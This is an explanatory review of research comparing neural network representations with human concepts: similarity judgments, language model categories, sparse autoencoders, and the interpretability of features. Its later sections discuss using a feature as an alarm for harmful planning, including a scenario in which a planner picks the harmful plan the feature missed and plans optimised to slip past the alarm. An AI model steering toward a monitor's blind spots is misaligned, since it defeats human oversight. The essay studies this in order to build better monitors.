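In the example, any two of the three people differ on two triplets out of three, so every distance between people is 2/3. The network that follows the majority is only 1/3 from each person, closer than any two people are to each other, so with enough data we could tell that it is too typical to be a person. The network that copies Ann has distances of 0, 2/3 and 2/3, which are much more like the distances between people.

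In some recordings from the macaque inferotemporal cortex, networks already predict one animal's responses about 90% as well as another animal's brain does. Feather and colleagues conclude that researchers need new benchmarks for this area, because little of the remaining gap is specific to networks. In a frontal area of the brain, the best models still predict responses much less well than another animal's brain does.

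Passing a test with few participants is weak evidence that a network matches people, since a small sample may not reveal a real difference. It would also help to calculate each person's average distance from everyone else and compare the network's average distance from people with these values. A network with a larger average distance than the most unusual careful participant would be a clear mismatch.

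Such a test needs participants to judge the same triplets, and to judge some of them twice. Most collections lack such data. In THINGS, for example, two participants will rarely have judged the same triplet. The repeats matter because a 60–40 split can arise when everyone is unsure or when 60% firmly hold one view and 40% the other. A network that gives the two answers probabilities of 0.6 and 0.4 would resemble people in the first case but nobody in the second.

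Murthy, Ullman and Hu (2024) used repeats in this way in *One fish, two fish, but not the whole sea*. When people twice chose a colour to go with a word, their two choices were generally closer to each other than to other people's, so the differences between individuals were real. The researchers then had ten small language models each simulate 150 people, either by making the model's answers more random or by giving it invented biographies. None came close to human diversity, and models trained further on preference judgments usually varied less than their counterparts without that training. Prompting one model repeatedly is therefore a poor substitute for a population. Fitting a separate copy to each participant, as Wei and colleagues did with handwritten digits, gives each copy a particular person to match.

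## How far do the findings from vision help in finding human concepts inside large models?

Because people's concepts differ, anyone looking for a human concept inside a large model has to decide whose version to look for. Suppose an engineer has settled this for the concept of harm, and wants an alarm that sounds whenever a model plans something harmful. The alarm will work only if four claims are true:

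- The model contains something that corresponds to the concept.
- The engineer has a method that can find it.
- Its edges match the human concept in new cases, including doubtful ones.
- The model uses it when it plans.

Most vision experiments test only one of these claims. Linear probing gives the best evidence that a network contains a grouping, as it did for SigLIP's broad categories. Attempts to name a network's dimensions test whether a method can find a concept. Doubtful cases, such as cow-shaped mugs, test the concept's boundaries. To learn whether a network uses a concept, researchers have to intervene, as Li and colleagues did when they shuffled DINOv2's signal about objects. A high similarity score is mainly evidence that the network contains the concept.

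### Do language models contain human concepts?

Language models learn from text that people wrote, and the words in it already group things the way people do. We might therefore expect language models to match human concepts better than networks that learn only from pictures.

*Uncovering the Computational Ingredients of Human-Like Representations in Large Language Models* (Studdiford, Rogers and colleagues, 2025) tested 77 open models on 128 of the THINGS objects. Each model answered 35,000 questions about which of two objects was more similar to a third. The researchers used each model's answers to place the objects in a 30-dimensional space, rotated and rescaled that space to fit the one built from people's choices, and measured how much of the human arrangement it explained.

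Instruction tuning, or further training on following instructions, was the strongest predictor of a human-like arrangement. Larger models also did better, but size explained nothing further after controlling for other differences between the models. Models trained on pictures as well as text did no better than text-only ones. GPT-5.4 did worse than some open models with much lower scores on standard tests of ability. FastText, an older method that gives each word a single fixed list of numbers, did surprisingly well. Much of the human arrangement therefore seems to be available from simple patterns of word co-occurrence.

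These results come from the models' answers, and Du's comparison showed that answers can differ from internal representations. Instruction tuning may have made the models' concepts more human-like, or only made them better at answering the question.

Shani, Soffer and colleagues (2025), in *From Tokens to Thoughts*, took 1,049 items from classic psychology experiments, in 34 categories such as birds and furniture, and clustered each model's representations of the words. They scored how well the clusters matched the human categories, with 0 for chance and 1 for a perfect match. More than 40 models averaged about 0.55 at their best layers. BERT, a small model from 2018, reached 0.60, and fixed word vectors like FastText's did about as well as much larger models.

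The models did much worse on typicality. In a human-like space, "robin" would be closer to "bird" than "penguin" is. For most models, the rank correlation between this closeness and people's typicality ratings was below 0.2. The layers that separated the categories best did worse on typicality than the input layer.

Shani and colleagues say the clusters show that models capture the boundaries of human categories. This reading is generous because most of the items clearly belong to their category, so two systems could form the same clusters and still disagree about whether a bandage is clothing. Class-boundary triplets provide little evidence about boundaries for the same reason. The typicality result, however, may be too pessimistic, because it uses unadjusted cosine similarities, which often missed information that vision networks contained.

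Language models seem to share some structure with vision models. Ramidi and Scharp describe an experiment in which Schnaus and colleagues matched pictures to the names of ten categories without any paired examples, using only the similarities within a vision model and those within a language model. They matched 51.1% of the pictures correctly, compared with 10% for guessing.

### Is the match as good for abstract concepts?

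The THINGS objects are all concrete, whereas harm is abstract. Even among those objects, Studdiford and colleagues found a closer match between models and people for more concrete and typical objects, and a poorer match for words with several meanings. They repeated the study with 213 emotion words and found that largely the same model properties predicted a good match.

A different task shows a much larger gap. In *The Grounding Gap*, Chlapanis, Menis Mastromichalakis and Papadimitriou (2026) asked 21 models to list four things that come to mind for each of 293 abstract nouns. For "art", a person might think of a colourful painting, a feeling of awe or a favourite concert. The researchers sorted the answers into four kinds: sensory experience and movement, emotions and other inner states, social life, and associations between words. They checked whether models and people gave each kind of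 answer for the same nouns.

The best model's answers correlated with people's at about 0.38, while two groups of people would correlate with each other at about 0.97. The models gave too many word associations and too few emotions. Larger models weren't reliably closer to people, and the models resembled one another more than they resembled people.

When the researchers instead asked the models to rate nouns on stated dimensions, such as how much a word relates to emotion, the best model reached 0.76 against a human ceiling of about 0.87. This resembles the effect of linear probing on vision networks. The models have much of the information but weight it differently when they aren't asked for it.

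The two studies disagree about instruction tuning. Chlapanis and colleagues found that models without it were moderately closer to people, although those models needed worked examples in the prompt, which may have influenced their answers. Instruction tuning might make a model better at answering a direct question about similarity but make its free associations less human. If so, whether a model seems to have a human concept of harm could depend on how someone asks.

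### How does a sparse autoencoder look for concepts?

Even if a model contains a human concept, an engineer has to find it among thousands of numbers. Researchers first looked for concepts in single units. In 2017 David Bau and colleagues introduced Network Dissection, which used photographs where people had marked colours, materials, parts and objects. They compared the region where a unit was most active with each marked region, and counted the unit as a detector for the marked concept if the overlap was above 0.04.

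Freiesleben points out how low that threshold is. Even the best examples overlapped by only about 0.3. In the network with the best results, about three quarters of the concepts matched no unit, while "airplane" matched up to 37. In a follow-up, removing units lowered accuracy on the related category by about 8% on average, and by 50% in one extreme case. Network Dissection was an important early attempt to compare networks systematically, but it gives little reason to expect one unit per concept.

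A single unit often responds to several unrelated things, such as cat heads, car fronts and bee bodies. One explanation is that a network represents more concepts than it has units, by giving each concept its own direction in the space of representations and letting the directions overlap.

A sparse autoencoder tries to recover those directions. It is a small network that rewrites each representation $x$ as a sum of a few entries from a large dictionary:

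$$f = \sigma(W_{\text{enc}}\,x + b_{\text{enc}}), \qquad \hat{x} = W_{\text{dec}}\,f + b_{\text{dec}}.$$

Each number in $f$ says how active one dictionary entry, or feature, is. The function $\sigma$ sets most of these numbers to zero and keeps the rest positive. Each column of $W_{\text{dec}}$ is the direction that belongs to one feature. Training minimises

$$\|x-\hat{x}\|^2 + \lambda\,S(f),$$

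where the first term measures how badly the sum reproduces the original and the second penalises using many features. Nobody tells the autoencoder which concepts to look for. Afterwards, researchers look at the pictures or passages that activate a feature most strongly and give it a name.

The engineer could also start from examples. A method called testing with concept activation vectors takes some cases that show a concept and some that don't, and finds the direction that best separates them. Freiesleben warns that if basketballs are the only orange things among the examples, the direction may represent the color orange rather than basketballs.

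### Can people tell what a feature stands for?

Colin, Goetschalckx and colleagues (2026), in *Capability ≠ Interpretability*, tested this on six vision transformers, two trained on category labels and four foundation models. They trained an autoencoder on each network's representations of about 1.28 million ImageNet pictures, which gave up to 7,680 features per network. They then chose 559 varied pictures and, for each one, took the three features that mattered most to a simple classifier on top of the network.

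Participants saw nine photographs that strongly activated a feature, heat maps of where it was active, and an artificial picture designed to activate it. Some then saw a new photograph and clicked where they thought the feature would be active. Others described the feature in words and rated their confidence from 1 to 5. The results cover about 13,400 responses from the 377 people who passed the quality checks.

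A click on a point of average activity scored 50 and one on the most active point scored 100. If the average is higher than 70% of the picture's pixels, for example, and someone clicks on a point higher than 94% of them, the click covers 24 of the remaining 30 percentage points and scores 90. The researchers also used CLIP to measure how well each description fitted the photographs, and they measured how similar different people's descriptions were. A description of the wrong feature would score about 0.19 for fit.

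| Network | Pointing | Fit of descriptions | Agreement between people | Confidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ViT-S (small classifier) | 80.3 | 0.274 | 0.493 | 3.43 |
| ViT-B (medium classifier) | 86.0 | 0.273 | 0.519 | 3.61 |
| DINOv2 | 71.0 | 0.259 | 0.433 | 3.68 |
| DINOv3 | 79.6 | 0.260 | 0.458 | 3.41 |
| CLIP | 79.7 | 0.266 | 0.440 | 3.51 |
| SigLIP | 71.4 | 0.253 | 0.443 | 3.38 |

The four foundation models are the same size as ViT-B, and people understood their features less well on all three measures. The classifiers may have had an advantage, because the pictures came from a collection organised by category labels and the classifiers had learned from such labels.

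People's confidence was a poor guide to their accuracy. They felt surest about DINOv2's features, yet DINOv2 came last for both pointing and agreement, so an engineer who feels certain of what a feature means may be wrong.

Colin and colleagues conclude that a network's capability is unrelated to its interpretability. None of the correlations between interpretability and classification or segmentation performance was significant, but the study had only six networks. Some correlations were also strongly negative, such as the −0.77 between segmentation performance and the fit of descriptions, so more capable networks may still tend to have less readable features. Capability doesn't fully explain the differences in interpretability, though, since DINOv2 and SigLIP classify about as well as CLIP but scored about eight points lower for pointing.

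Two other properties did predict interpretability. One was locality, or how concentrated a feature's activity is in a small region of the picture, which had a rank correlation of 0.91 with pointing. When a feature is active over half a photograph, people have little idea which property it responds to. DINOv3, whose training encourages local features, did much better than DINOv2.

The other property was agreement with people about broad categories, which had a rank correlation of 0.84 with pointing on THINGS. Agreement about fine distinctions did not predict pointing. This fits the finding that people can interpret dimensions more easily when many networks share them. If the result holds up, odd-one-out scores could help engineers choose which network to search.

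But the result is hard to reconcile with the scores on Levels, where ViT-B was barely above guessing on broad triplets and DINOv2 did far better. For the correlation to reach 0.84, ViT-B must have been among the better networks at matching people's broad groupings. The two teams may have used differently trained versions of ViT-B or measured agreement differently.

The experiment also did not test whether people could tell if a feature was active in a picture at all. They only had to say where it was active, so they could have scored well on a feature like VGG-16's misleading "animal" dimension without discovering that it also responded to cages.

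An older kind of test asked people to choose between two pictures, one of which activated the feature. When Colin and colleagues replaced the informative example pictures with ones that gave almost no information about the feature, people still chose correctly 60% of the time for one network and 54% for another. They could apparently rule out the wrong answer without understanding the feature.

### Are the features the model's own units?

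Researchers choose how many entries a dictionary has, but nobody knows how many features the model has. The review *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (2026) therefore keeps the two numbers apart. It also prefers to call the dictionary's entries "latents", because the method has to establish whether they correspond to the model's own features.

The size of a sparse autoencoder affects which concepts it finds. Leask, Bussmann and colleagues (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis*, trained eight autoencoders on one layer of GPT-2, a small language model, with between 768 and 98,304 features. They then added features from larger autoencoders to smaller ones. Some reduced the reconstruction error, so the smaller autoencoder had lacked information that they captured. Others mostly duplicated features the smaller autoencoder already had, and reduced the error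 only when they replaced those features.

Larger dictionaries also combine concepts. Suppose a model represents "blue" as (1, 0) and "square" as (0, 1), so that a blue square is (1, 1). A small dictionary can describe it with two features, each with an activity of 1. A larger one might add a feature for blue squares, with direction (0.71, 0.71) and activity 1.41. Both descriptions are exact, but if the penalty is the sum of the activities, the combined feature lowers it from 2 to 1.41. Training therefore favours the combined feature, even though it adds no new information.

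Leask and colleagues found such combinations by training a second autoencoder on the first one's dictionary. The second autoencoder broke a feature for "Einstein" into "scientist", "Germany" and "famous person", among others. For the engineer, a dictionary of one size might have a single feature for harm, while a dictionary of another size has separate features for violence, fraud and poisoning and none for harm in general. With the second dictionary, an alarm attached only to the violence feature would miss fraud. Leask and colleagues recommend trying several dictionary sizes and choosing the one that suits the task.

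Using many features together doesn't solve this problem. Bolik, Stöpler and Andrzejak (2026), in *Beyond a Bag of Features*, repeated Shani's tests with sets of active features. They measured the similarity of two words by dividing the number of features active for both by the number active for at least one. In a small Gemma model, these sets recovered human categories no better than the ordinary representations, and their typicality rankings were essentially unrelated to people's.

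Bolik and colleagues also added adjectives to nouns. A yellow shovel is still a shovel, so "yellow shovel" should keep the features for "shovel" and add some for "yellow". In artificial data with known features, large enough autoencoders behaved this way. In real language models, the change in features didn't match how much people would say the concept had changed. A rule that relies on a particular set of features could therefore fail when someone rephrases a request.

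### Do the edges hold for concepts like harm?

For honesty, the counterpart of digits that look partly like a 4 and partly like a 9 might be a series of cases running from a plain lie to a misleading half-truth to a tactful silence. People would disagree about many of these cases, and no standard labels would settle the disagreements. *Are You Thinking What I am Thinking?* (2026) gives hate speech as an example of a category on which even trained annotators systematically disagree.

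The engineer also can't find the human boundary by looking for places where a model's representations stretch. *Categorical Perception in Large Language Model Hidden States* (2026) reports stretching between 9 and 10 and between 99 and 100, where the number of digits changes. It attributes this to how numbers are written and split into pieces for the model, so the effect can occur without any knowledge of a category. A stretch between two descriptions of a plan could likewise come from their wording.

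A feature's errors at the edges of a concept matter more when a search is likely to find them. Suppose a planner produces 1,000 plans, 100 of which would hurt someone. A feature that detects harm flags 99 of those and no harmless plans, so it classifies 99.9% of the plans correctly. If harmful shortcuts get the job done fastest, the planner will discard the 99 flagged plans and choose the one that the feature missed. A test on randomly chosen plans would barely reveal the problem.

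Such cases are easy to find in vision networks. Freiesleben describes how noise too faint for people to notice made a classifier label a panda a gibbon, and how a small printed patch made classifiers label whatever was next to it a toaster. These pictures are rare among ordinary photographs, but a search that targets the network's weaknesses finds them quickly.

A language model's concept of harm may be less fragile than an old classifier's concept of a panda. The language model can learn the concept from many kinds of text, including stories, laws and arguments about hard cases, while a classifier gets only pictures and labels. In Wei's experiments with digits, training a network on people's answers to ambiguous pictures brought its uncertainty much closer to theirs. The same procedure could work for harm if engineers collected plans that were hard to judge and had several people assess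 each one. They would still need to test the result on plans that an optimiser had chosen to get past the alarm.

### Does the model use what the method finds?

Chlapanis and colleagues tested whether features inside a Gemma model affected what it wrote. They looked for features whose activity correlated with human ratings of words, and for most of the rated dimensions the best features had correlations of 0.6 to 0.8. They then held a feature at a high value while the model listed properties of abstract nouns. With the feature for social content, the share of social properties rose by 14.7%, and with the one for inner states, the share of emotional properties rose by 9.4%.

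These features can influence what the model writes. The researchers treat this result only as a check on their labels for the features, because forcing a feature to a high value overrides the model's normal processing. Some of the features also responded to words outside their category.

Sofroniew, Kauvar and colleagues (2026), in *Emotion Concepts and their Function in a Large Language Model*, found that directions for emotions inside Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5 applied across different contexts and influenced the model's output. They used stories whose writer had to avoid naming the emotion, to rule out that the directions stood only for words.

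*World Properties without World Models* (2026) questions that precaution. One story for "desperate" describes a man who faces arrest, has lost his job and has been left by his wife. The story never uses the word "desperate", but it is full of words that often appear near it. By averaging fixed word vectors over stories written in the same way, the researchers could also identify the emotions, even in stories on new topics. Directions learned from stories did better than those based on the emotion words alone, but a good part of what they captured was already in the word vectors.

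The effect on Claude's output holds despite this objection, but it becomes less clear what the directions represent. That would matter for the alarm, because a feature that responds to words found near "harm" might react to a crime novel and miss a dangerous plan written in the neutral language of a maintenance schedule.

An alarm also needs stronger evidence than steering provides, because turning a feature up shows only that it can affect the output. The engineer needs to know that the model can't plan harm while the feature is inactive, which requires removing the feature and checking whether the ability disappears. If the model represents harm in several places, as one classifier represented airplanes in 37 units, removing one feature may have little effect. *When the Coffee Feature Activates on Coffins* (2026) likewise argues that a feature's human-sounding description isn't enough,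 and that many features don't fit human categories cleanly.

### What if people have no word for the concept?

All of this assumes that the engineer knows which concept to look for. Hewitt, Geirhos and Kim (2025), in *We Can't Understand AI Using our Existing Vocabulary*, argue that some of a model's concepts have no human name. Their best-known example is a move in the second game of AlphaGo's 2016 match against the Go champion Lee Sedol. The move surprised top players, and Hewitt and colleagues suggest that it came from a pattern nobody had thought of.

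They also warn of confirmation bias. In 2017, OpenAI found a unit in a language model whose activity roughly followed whether a text was positive or negative, and it became known as the "sentiment neuron". Hewitt and colleagues would give the unit a new name, as a reminder that what it tracks probably differs from what people mean by sentiment. They propose teaching models new words for such concepts by training only the list of numbers that represents each word.

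In a follow-up, *Neologism Learning for Controllability and Self-Verbalization* (2025), researchers trained a new word that made a small Gemma model answer in a single sentence. When they asked the model for synonyms, one of its suggestions was "lack". They call such words machine-only synonyms because the words affect the model in a way that people wouldn't expect from their meaning.

Hewitt and colleagues expect the gap between human and machine concepts to widen once models can do things that people can't, although one could argue that it will close as models improve. They assume that people and machines have different concepts, so their argument is weaker evidence that the difference is large. The vision results support a moderate version of this assumption, since many dimensions that matter to one network had no human name and no counterpart in other networks.

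Chess offers more direct evidence, because AlphaZero learned the game by playing against itself, not from human games. Schut, Tomašev and colleagues (2023), in *Bridging the Human–AI Knowledge Gap*, extracted new concepts from its representations and tested whether the network used them by strengthening them and observing the effect. They taught the concepts to four leading grandmasters through example positions. All four got better at finding AlphaZero's moves in positions of the same kind, by between 6 and 42 percentage points. Four players are too few to estimate the usual size of the effect, but they evidently could learn something from concepts that had no name.

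Another chess network seems to move away from human concepts as it processes a position. In *Exploring Human-AI Conceptual Alignment through the Prism of Chess*, Lomasov, Goldfeder and colleagues (2025) could read ideas such as control of the centre from the network's early layers with up to 85% accuracy, but from its deeper layers with only 50 to 65%. In vision networks, too, human-like grouping of parts and objects was often clearer in the middle layers than near the output. An engineer could therefore find a good match for a human concept in one layer while the network's decision depends on something else in a later layer.

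Chess players can at least test an unfamiliar concept by seeing whether using it helps them win games. But suppose a model's plan for a power grid is dangerous because it relies on a pattern that no engineer has noticed. A feature for harm that matched people's judgments perfectly would stay inactive, because the people who supplied those judgments would also have thought the plan was safe.
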